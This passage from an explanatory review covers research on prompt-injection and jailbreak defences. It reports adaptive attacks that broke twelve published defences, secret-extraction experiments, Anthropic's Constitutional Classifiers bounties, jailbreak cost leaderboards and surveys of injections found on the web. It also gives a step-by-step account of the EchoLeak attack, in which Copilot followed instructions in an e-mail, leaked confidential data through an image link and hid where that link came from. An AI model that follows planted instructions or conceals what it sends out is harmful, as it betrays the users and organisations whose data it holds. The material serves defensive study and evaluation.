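The search attack succeeded on 76% of tasks against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B without information about how MELON works, because some injections happened to take effect only in the first run. Giving the attacker this information raised the rate to 95%. The attacking model quickly learned to write instructions for the agent to carry out the attacker's task unless it was summarising.

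The table gives results for all 12 defences as percentages. The fixed attack is a single template from AgentDojo, so the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested on other benchmarks have no entry for it. The last column shows the share of AgentDojo tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Defence | Model or test | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
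| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 100 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 99 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 95 | 73 |
| RPO | HarmBench | – | 98 | – |
| Circuit Breakers | HarmBench | – | 100 | – |
| StruQ | Forced-phrase test | – | 100 | – |
| MetaSecAlign | Its own 70B model | 5 | 96 | 73 |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 90 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26 | 94 | 72 |
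| Model Armor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 90 | 59 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 71 | 39 |
| Data Sentinel | Task-switching test | – | over 80 (accuracy on the attacker's task) | – |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 89 | 58 |

The GPT-5 Mini results, which are not in the table, show how badly a static test can mislead. The fixed template never worked on this model, even without a defence, so a developer could have added a useless defence and reported a perfect score. The search attack succeeded on 75% of tasks without a defence and on 47% to 81% with one, depending on the defence.

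### How far the results reach

Few real attackers have the budget that Nasr and colleagues allow, which is enough to train a language model against a single defence. The search attack often needed much less, though. In its successful runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 14 to 46, depending on the defence. Feedback is a more serious difference from real conditions, because someone who plants text on a web page usually cannot see how a stranger's agent responds, let alone read a detector's confidence score. If the defence is public, they can rehearse on their own copy, but that copy may differ from the system they want to attack.

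The study tested most defences alone, while companies tend to combine them. When it paired MetaSecAlign with PIGuard, an external defence, the attack success rate fell from 96% to 64%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 73% to 38%. Pairing MetaSecAlign with MELON, another external defence, lowered the success rate to 84%. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past several guardrails at once, but these combinations are very different from commercial safeguards such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which outside testers have attacked in paid programmes. The study also left out agents that fix their plan before reading any outside text, because their design rules out most of the chosen attacks.

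The percentages can't be used to rank the defences either, because RPO's 98% comes from jailbreak requests and Protect AI's 90% from hijacked office tasks, with different models and attackers. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) built *PIArena*, a shared testing platform, to make such comparisons possible. They also note that many defences first reported as effective later showed limited robustness.

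### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues could compare the search program with the human participants on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The program succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries. On each combination, at least one participant succeeded.

This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each combination while the program had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. A skilled person and a good search program therefore seem roughly comparable, and much of the crowd's advantage may come from its size and variety. That advantage still matters for a public product, which has to withstand everyone who attacks it.

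The success rate per human submission was much lower, and in some cases it fell sharply with a defence, but these rates are too noisy to measure a defence's strength. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% with it. On another task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 9.3% without PromptGuard to 23.8% with it. PromptGuard only blocks text, so it cannot make a model easier to hijack. The increase probably reflects differences in who tried each version and how often.

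### Matching a secret in ordinary code

A later study, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), reported a defence that withstood adaptive attacks. The researchers put three secrets, such as an access token, into the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro and told an attacking model to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round, kept the five that had revealed most, and combined rewritten versions of them with new ideas. The researchers tested nine configurations, one with no defence, over more than 20,000 attacks.

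Five of the defences eventually allowed a reply that scored at least 0.9 on a leak scale from 0 to 1, which in practice means revealing all three secrets. A filter on incoming messages failed in round 39, and rules telling the model never to reveal credentials failed in round 49. Marking off the user's text with tags lasted until round 84. Ranking the system prompt above the user's messages lasted until round 247, and stating the security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt lasted until round 277.

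The attacks made little progress for a long time, then suddenly succeeded. After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, the defence with rules at both ends had leaked only a fragment of its instructions. A tester who stopped there would have thought it nearly secure.

Only the two configurations with an output filter never leaked. The filter is a short piece of ordinary code that blocks any reply in which it finds part of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran each configuration three times, for 500 rounds per run. They report 15,000 attacks in total, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000.

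Matching a known secret is much easier than judging harm. The developer knows which strings must not appear, so the program just compares text with text, and no clever wording can change how it does that. The incoming filter had no such list, because a person can ask for a secret in endless ways. Harmful answers can't be listed in advance either. Whether a paragraph of chemistry is dangerous depends on its details and on what the reader could do with it, so the developer needs a model to judge it, and an attacker can try to fool that model. Judging an agent's actions raises the same problem, since an e-mail to a new address may be exactly what the user wanted.

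The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the scoring program, like the filter, searched for exact strings. The filter therefore blocked almost everything that the scorer could have counted as a leak. If the attacker had persuaded the model to write a secret in code or spell it out letter by letter, the reply would have passed the filter and the scorer would not have counted it as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and they recommend its product. They also advise keeping secrets out of prompts, which is safer than filtering because the model then has no secret to leak.

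All the other defences combined, without the output filter, did better than the headline result suggests. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, but the worst score was 0.10. A single exact secret would have scored 0.30, so the scorer detected no exact secrets.

The team also tested three undefended models with their usual safety settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all the secrets within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. But each model was attacking a copy of itself, so Claude may have been a stronger defender, a weaker attacker, or both.

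### One attempt against fifteen

Jain and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from trying again. Each of the 21 scenarios in their benchmark gives the defending model a job, such as reviewing a paper or drafting replies to customers, and defines a breach that a program can check. The attacking model has up to 15 rounds and can see earlier replies, but the defending model starts afresh each round, as if the attacker had opened a new chat.

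Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender in a set of 945 contests. In the first round, attackers succeeded in none of the contests against Claude or GPT-5.4 and in 1% against Gemini. By round 15, they had succeeded in 7.9% against Claude, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the success rates were still rising.

Repeated tries alone could explain this increase, even if the attackers learned nothing. An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each independent try would succeed at least once in 15 tries about 14% of the time, which is close to Gemini's figure. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on three scenarios, giving every attacker 15 tries but letting only some see their earlier attempts. The attackers who could see them succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and the others succeeded in none.

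In another test, attackers succeeded in 17 of 54 contests when the defending model could see the earlier conversation, compared with 31 of 54 when it started afresh each round. A service that looks for patterns across a user's messages may therefore stop attacks that would succeed if it checked each chat in isolation.

The models had very different weaknesses, which their overall scores did not show. In a larger test of a scenario with a secret password, attackers succeeded in 30 of 60 contests against Claude but 3 of 60 against Gemini. When attackers forged authority, for example by falsely claiming that a paper's reviewers had changed their scores, they succeeded in 26 of 60 contests against Gemini and never against Claude.

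A one-paragraph instruction to trust the original task over later additions reduced attackers' successes across six scenarios from 110 to 70 of 270 contests. Successes with forged reviews fell from 13 of 45 contests to none, but in the password scenario attackers succeeded in 18 of 45 contests both with and without the instruction. Text added to the prompt can therefore fix a specific weakness, even against an attacker who learns from replies. This doesn't conflict with Nasr and colleagues' finding that such defences fail, because they allowed attackers over 50 times as many attempts.

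The main experiment had only five contests for each scenario and pair of models. The defending models could not use tools, so their mistakes had no effects outside the conversation. The attacking models may also have refused to try some methods that a person would use.

### More training attacks or more varied ones

Many developers harden an agent by running an automated attacker against it, collecting the injections that work, and training the agent to ignore them. He and colleagues tested the assumption that attackers that find more injections produce safer agents.

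He and colleagues compared two published attack programs that use reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer. *PISmith* (2026) reports a success rate of 0.95 against GPT-5-nano, a model on which every fixed attack failed. In the comparison, PISmith hijacked Qwen3-4B on 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33% and collected 4,282. He and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and attacked both copies in three new ways. In the most successful of the three attacks, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked on 47.5% of tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's on 27.5%.

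PISmith's larger collection gave the worse result in three of four such comparisons, but the numbers are small. As Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the main result is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40 that the researchers chose because simple attacks had already worked on them. In the other three comparisons, the collections differed by only one or two tasks. The experiment also compares two kinds of training, so it does not show that training an agent on injections makes it worse than not training it on them.

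He and colleagues suspect that the attack programs kept rewording the same few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both programs are designed to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording, which an attacker can produce by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To test this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each injection worked, then measured how well the tricks found so far could explain an unfamiliar set of attacks. Neither program's collection of tricks improved much on this measure after the early stages.

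The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking model for successful injections that use a new trick. It collected 8,299 injections, more than PISmith did, yet training on them in the same way reduced the worst hijacking rate to 20%. Having more injections was therefore not harmful in itself. Their variety is a plausible reason for the improvement, although the researchers also sampled the collections differently.

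The full PIPETTE system also trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. After this training, search programs with about 250 tries per task hijacked at most 10% of tasks on any of the three models tested. The rate on the most vulnerable model, GPT-OSS-20B, had been 92.5%. The agents also remained useful, with Qwen3-4B completing 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% before.

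These search programs adapted to the agent's replies, but they had no instructions about how PIPETTE works. In the MELON test, adding such information about the defence raised the attack's success rate from 76% to 95%. The attacking model was also small, at 4 billion parameters. The same programs hijacked at most 12.5% of tasks against a small version of MetaSecAlign, whereas Nasr and colleagues used a much stronger attacking model and reached 96% against the larger version. The tasks and target models differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that PIPETTE has not yet been tested against an attack as strong as those that broke the 12 earlier defences.

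## Red-teaming the safeguards of commercial models

The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were mostly research prototypes and openly available detectors. A company can test a commercial safeguard by paying people to attack it, often through a bug bounty, in which it sets a target and some rules and rewards anyone who succeeds. The evidence is usually the hours people worked, the breaks they found and the prizes they won, all of which depend heavily on how the rules define a break.

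Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has published results of this kind for several versions of one safeguard.

### Detectors trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a pair of detectors that developers train without collecting real attacks. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers of every kind on the list. Programs translate and paraphrase these examples and disguise them in the style of known jailbreaks, and an automated attacker adds more. The developers fine-tune the detectors on all these examples and a large pool of harmless text. To cover a new danger, they can edit the list and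 generate new examples.

One detector checks what the user sends. The other checks the model's answer as it is generated and, after every token, estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

The main target is the universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a safeguard on most forbidden requests. Sharma and colleagues reason that an occasional answer that slipped past the safeguard would be of little use to an untrained person trying to build a weapon, because that person would need detailed help with many steps and could not tell which answers were wrong.

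### A bounty on the prototype

Anthropic ran the first bounty through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. It invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 took an active part. Anthropic told them how the system was built, and they had to find a single method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top prize was $15,000.

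Sharma and colleagues drew up a marking scheme from the answers that a model without safeguards gave to the same questions. An answer counted as a break if it scored at least half of the unguarded model's average. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. No report matched the unguarded model's level of detail on more than five questions. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, nearly all of it for partial successes.

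Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants worked 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They adjusted the logs using participants' self-reported hours, so the true figure may be lower. The often-repeated figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from this estimate.

Many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the marking scheme more than in the detectors. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that gained marks through their length. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the detector had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues left this report out of the results because the detector itself had worked, although a real attacker could also have used the fault.

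The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have deployed it. The thousands of hours of red-teaming therefore tested a system that no customer ever used.

### The later version and the public demonstration

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller detectors, for chemical weapons only, with a much longer list of permitted content. They tested this version with automated attacks instead of a bounty. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the project, reports that 86% of the attacks succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% with the detectors. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more on chemistry questions. Running the model with the detectors took 23.7% more computation.

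This was a static test, although it included some attack styles the developers had kept out of the training data. Live testing by people followed in February 2025, when Anthropic put a version guarding against chemical weapons questions online for a week and invited anyone to try to get it to answer eight of them. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four entrants had by the end. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Another came close to a universal jailbreak, but had to feed the model parts of the last answer. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

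Anthropic counts 339 serious participants, those who passed at least one question, and about 3,700 hours of work. It points out that the demonstration made attacks easier in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the detectors unchanged all week, while in ordinary service it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses as it found them. On the other hand, a real attacker would have more than a week.

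### Rare attacks and false alarms

A false positive rate of 0.38% sounds negligible, but harmful requests are much rarer than harmless ones. Suppose that 10 requests in a million are harmful, and treat the later version as a detector that catches 95.6% of them and wrongly flags 0.38% of the rest. It will flag

0.956 × 10 ≈ 10 harmful requests, and

0.0038 × 999,990 ≈ 3,800 harmless ones.

Only about 1 flagged request in 400 is harmful. Perfect detection would barely change this, since it would catch less than half a request more per million. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would leave about 500 false alarms and raise the share of harmful requests to about 1 in 50. (The example simplifies the results a little. The 95.6% includes attacks that Claude itself refused, and the 0.38 points come from a small sample.)

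A provider therefore can't treat one flag as proof of bad intent. Repeated flags from the same account are stronger evidence, and Anthropic suggests investigating the users behind them. But harmless users can also trigger many flags. A toxicology student, for example, will ask many questions that look suspicious.

Some developers deliberately accept more false alarms. Anthropic says it gave the cybersecurity detectors for Claude Fable 5, which it released in 2026, a wider "safety margin" than those for earlier models. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and the detectors block some work, such as ordinary debugging, that Anthropic would prefer to allow.

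### Judging the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed in the original design. An attacker could scatter a forbidden request across harmless-looking pieces of text and have the model reassemble it, or get the model to answer in coded language that looked innocent without the question. Both attacks work because one detector reads only the input and the other reads only the output.

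These attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 32% under one attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between the two attacks because it suggests that someone could find one that reduces the model's performance less.

They replaced the two detectors with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt. It needed 50% more computation than the original pair, so they put a detector that needs less computation in front of it. This first detector checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the classifier. It can have a high false alarm rate because the exchanges it flags are checked again rather than refused.

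In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. As a model generates text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = W·ψ + b,

where ψ is the list of activations, W the weights and b a constant. A high z means that the exchange looks harmful. The developers train the probe on averages over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word doesn't set it off. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing to run.

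If the probe's score passes a threshold, a detector built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the detector 0.45. The combination works better than either one alone because they tend to make different mistakes. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of all exchanges to the detector, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

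The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is a method that gets answers to at least six of eight questions, with each answer earning at least half the marks of an unguarded model's. Computation is the amount used to run the detectors, scaled so that the original design is 100.

| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computation | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
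| Separate input and output detectors | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and detector | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version, with prizes of up to $35,000 on offer. They found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak.

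The clearest result is the saving in computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. It also reports an 87% fall in refusals, based on comparing 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025. The fall is about a third if the baseline is instead the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the original design. Both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

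There is only weak evidence that the final version is also the hardest to break. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none nearly half the time. Even at the original design's rate, they would reveal one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions, the prizes and the model behind the detectors between campaigns. A safer conclusion is that the final version is probably no weaker than the others and uses far less compute.

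### What a failed search is worth

The formula for repeated independent attempts can also be used to estimate an upper limit on the chance of success per attempt when every attempt has failed. If that chance were above about 3/N, the probability of N failures in a row would be less than 5%. Participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade in 569,000 attempts, which would seem to put the chance per attempt below about 1 in 190,000.

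That bound applies only to more attempts of the same kind. A bounty covers only the ideas its participants happened to have, unlike a proof, which covers every attack in a stated class, including those nobody has thought of. For example, Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

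Total hours can also overstate how thoroughly people searched. In the first bounty, 183 people spent 4,720 hours, or about 26 hours each on average. In later tests, people found four universal jailbreaks against separate input and output detectors, which by their own account took 27 hours on average, and only one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. Many participants in the first bounty may therefore have stopped too soon. The size of the prize also matters, since someone who values a jailbreak at more than $35,000 has reason to keep searching after a bounty hunter would give up.

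Even a failed search for weaknesses is useful evidence of how much effort an attack takes. If skilled people who know how a system works and get feedback on their answers need tens of hours to find a serious weakness, casual misusers will mostly fail, and the provider will have longer to notice a determined attacker.

The time needed to jailbreak a system is more informative when the same testers measure it on many systems. In the December talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute reported that every system tested could be jailbroken, but the time needed varied widely. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Scores on capability tests explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and Davies attributes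 the improvements to engineering work on safeguards.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

Companies set the rules of their own bounties, so outsiders can't easily compare their results. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran the same attacks against four leading models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and forums, and wrote software to combine them. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model and another 500 guided by experts. The requests covered five domains: cyberattacks, chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, and explosives. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

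Of the random combinations, 63 were universal on xAI's Grok 4.5 (about 1 in 16) and 18 were universal on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (about 1 in 56). FAR.AI's cost figure is the average amount an attacker would spend testing random combinations before finding a universal one, corrected for redundant combinations, and was $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could calculate only a lower bound on the cost of finding one. The reasoning resembles the 3/N rule. If more than about 3 combinations in 1,000 worked, 1,000 straight failures would be unlikely, so an attacker would probably have to test at least several hundred. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the organisation's press release, puts the bound at $14,200.

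These prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that the prices measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what anyone would pay for one. The announcement says the $58 attack on Grok works in every domain, but the technical report requires success in only one, and most of the jailbreaks from random search worked in just one.

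The low prices are more convincing than the high ones because a working jailbreak shows that a model is vulnerable, however the testers found it. The two models that resisted the attacks faced only fixed ones, since Timm and colleagues deliberately left out methods that adjust an attack to the target's replies. Even modest human help made a large difference on the weaker models. Of the 500 combinations that experts guided, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. FAR.AI was not a complete outsider, as it had red-teamed versions of Anthropic's detectors before it tested Claude. However, all four models faced the same attacks.

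An attacker can try another model when one refuses, so the strongest safeguards protect the public less than their own test results suggest. Newer models do not always have better safeguards. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

A model's ranking on jailbreaks may not predict its ranking on other attacks. Gray Swan (2026), a security company that also runs private tests for AI developers, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that includes prompt injection. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against the worst model, Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In the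 tracker's tests, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse also weakened under sustained pressure.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Prices and hours measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, but not how much harm it makes possible. This became a practical problem in 2026, when Amazon reported that it could get Claude Fable 5 to look for security holes by presenting the task as code repair. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* recounts that the US government responded with export restrictions and the model was unavailable for three weeks. Yet less capable models, including the open Kimi K2.7, could find the same holes.

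Anthropic published a draft severity scale when the model returned. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a similar framework for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes its four scores, each from 0 to 3:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
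- Capability scope: whether it works for one narrow task or for unrelated kinds of attack.
- Ease of deployment: how much skill and human steering it needs.
- Ease of discovery: whether finding it takes large resources or a quick search online.

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits the result in both directions, so a jailbreak that anyone could replace with an existing tool can't rate highly, however easy it is to use. The Fable 5 case would presumably have scored low on this measure.

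A jailbreak's severity rating can fall over time because it depends on what attackers already have. Anthropic's draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would give attackers no new capability.

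How well the framework works will depend on how much its users know about what other models and tools can do, which changes from month to month. The Forum invited comments on this first version until 21 December 2026 and, as Tom's Hardware notes, advised against relying on it before then. Business Standard says the framework is meant to help developers decide which weaknesses to fix first. Developers can do that only for jailbreaks they hear about, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to report them.

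## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

Bounties and laboratory tests show what people can do when invited to attack. To learn what attackers do uninvited, researchers search the public web for planted instructions and study flaws in products already in use. Most of this evidence concerns prompt injection, because anyone can find an injection on a web page, but only the provider sees a jailbreak typed into a chat.

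### Searching the web for injections

In April 2026, Google reported one of the largest searches for prompt injections on public web pages. Its researchers used Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. They first searched for stock phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the matching pages were articles about prompt injection, so the researchers used Google's Gemini model to classify whether each phrase was part of the page's subject, and people checked the results.

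Most of the injections were pranks, advertising, or attempts to influence how AI systems summarise a page or keep them from visiting it. One sent AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were attempts to steal data, and several were commands for the agent to delete the files on its user's computer. Google thinks these mostly came from site owners running experiments or playing pranks, and that the deletion commands were unlikely to work.

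Malicious injections rose by 32% between the snapshots of November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not publish the counts, which makes the rise hard to interpret. It could easily be chance if the count went from 25 to 33, but not if it went from 2,500 to 3,300, unless a few sites had copied the same injection onto hundreds of their own pages.

Such copying is common. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. These pages belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly, websites). They added 3,312 injections from two search engines for internet-connected machines. The table gives the purposes of all 15,387 injections, and its rows add up to more because one injection can have several purposes.

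| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

About 78% of the injections were in the site operator's own content, and most targeted web scrapers. Many of the attackers were therefore site operators trying to stop others from copying their work.

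Forcepoint, the company behind the travel-assistant demonstration, looked for more dangerous cases and found ten injections on live sites, which Sewani describes in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. One gives a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and the steps for confirming the payment. Another directs agents to a donation page run through Stripe, a payment processor. Both could work only on an agent that can make payments. Sewani considers the PayPal injection ready for immediate use, but names no agent that followed it and nobody who lost money. At least one of the ten may not be a real attack, because it includes a request for a secret key but also an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the term for the hidden answer in hacking contests.

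Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had reported the same PayPal page a month earlier, so adding up different companies' cases would count some of them twice. Unit 42 also found the most elaborate example, a page that advertises military glasses with fake customer comments. It contains 24 injection attempts, hidden in various ways, to make an automated ad checker approve the page. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has worked on an ad checker in use.

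According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani suspects organised tooling because the same wording appears on several sites. However, Khodayari and colleagues' results suggest that people may be copying well-known phrases without coordinating, since just 54 templates account for 95% of the injections they found, including the harmless ones.

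These searches were also poorly suited to finding sophisticated attacks, since all three teams relied on stock phrases. Many of the injections that evaded detectors in Nasr and colleagues' tests read like ordinary office notes, which a phrase search would miss. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, pages behind a login and sites that block crawlers, and a site can hide an injection from crawlers by showing it only to AI agents. Web searches also don't cover private e-mail, where the best-documented attack on a commercial assistant begins.

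### EchoLeak, from e-mail to fix

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their e-mails and files. Researchers at Aim Security, a security company, discovered it in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how the attack worked:

1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking e-mail. It phrases its instructions as a request to the human reader, and Microsoft's injection detector does not flag them.
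2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the attacker's e-mail along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions in the e-mail. It writes confidential details into the web address of an image and includes that image in its answer. A filter removes ordinary outside links but misses this one, which uses a less common format.
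4. The employee's software tries to load the image automatically. This sends out the address, with the confidential details in it, without a click from the employee.
5. A security rule blocks images from unknown sites, so the attacker has the request go through a Microsoft Teams service that the rule allows. The service contacts the attacker's server, which logs the details.

The employee would see at most a broken image. The e-mail also told Copilot not to mention it, so the answer did not show where the image came from.

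Aim reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and Aim published the details on 11 June. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US National Vulnerability Database is 7.5.

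Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being used to steal data from a production AI system. However, researchers carried out the theft as a demonstration, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

### Other disclosures and what they leave out

ShadowLeak, another flaw that researchers reported in 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an e-mail could make the agent search the inbox and send what it found to an attacker's site. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer might find no trace of it in its own logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw within about two months. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats ShadowLeak as a demonstration, not as evidence of attacks on the public.

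Researchers have continued to find such flaws in 2026. The Hacker News describes CoSnitch, a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot that Microsoft lists as CVE-2026-24301. Its discoverers found the weak point by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt could not run without any action from the user. They saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

In July 2026 the security company Manifold Security showed that any other browser extension could take control of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, explains that the assistant waits for a click before starting one of nine built-in tasks, but does not check that the click came from a person. Another extension can fake the click and make Claude read the user's e-mail, documents and calendar. Manifold rates the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user has allowed Claude to act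 without asking. The flaw is in the ordinary code around the model, so even a model that ignored every injected instruction would still be exposed.

None of these disclosures identifies a victim, and their number is a poor measure of how often attacks succeed because it depends on where researchers look. A company that pays for reports will probably receive more of them than one that ignores them, even if its products are safer. Companies that sell protection have a reason to publicise attempted attacks, while a company whose agent leaked data has a reason not to disclose it. Severity labels can also mislead. Unit 42 grades injections by the attacker's intent, so a page telling an AI system to delete its database is rated critical even if no agent would follow the instruction.

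### Keeping three capabilities apart

EchoLeak depended on Copilot being able to read private data, read text from outsiders, and produce answers that could cause a request to leave the company. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" and warned people not to give all three capabilities to one agent. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, because the attacker needs private data to steal, outside text in which to give instructions, and a way to send the data out.

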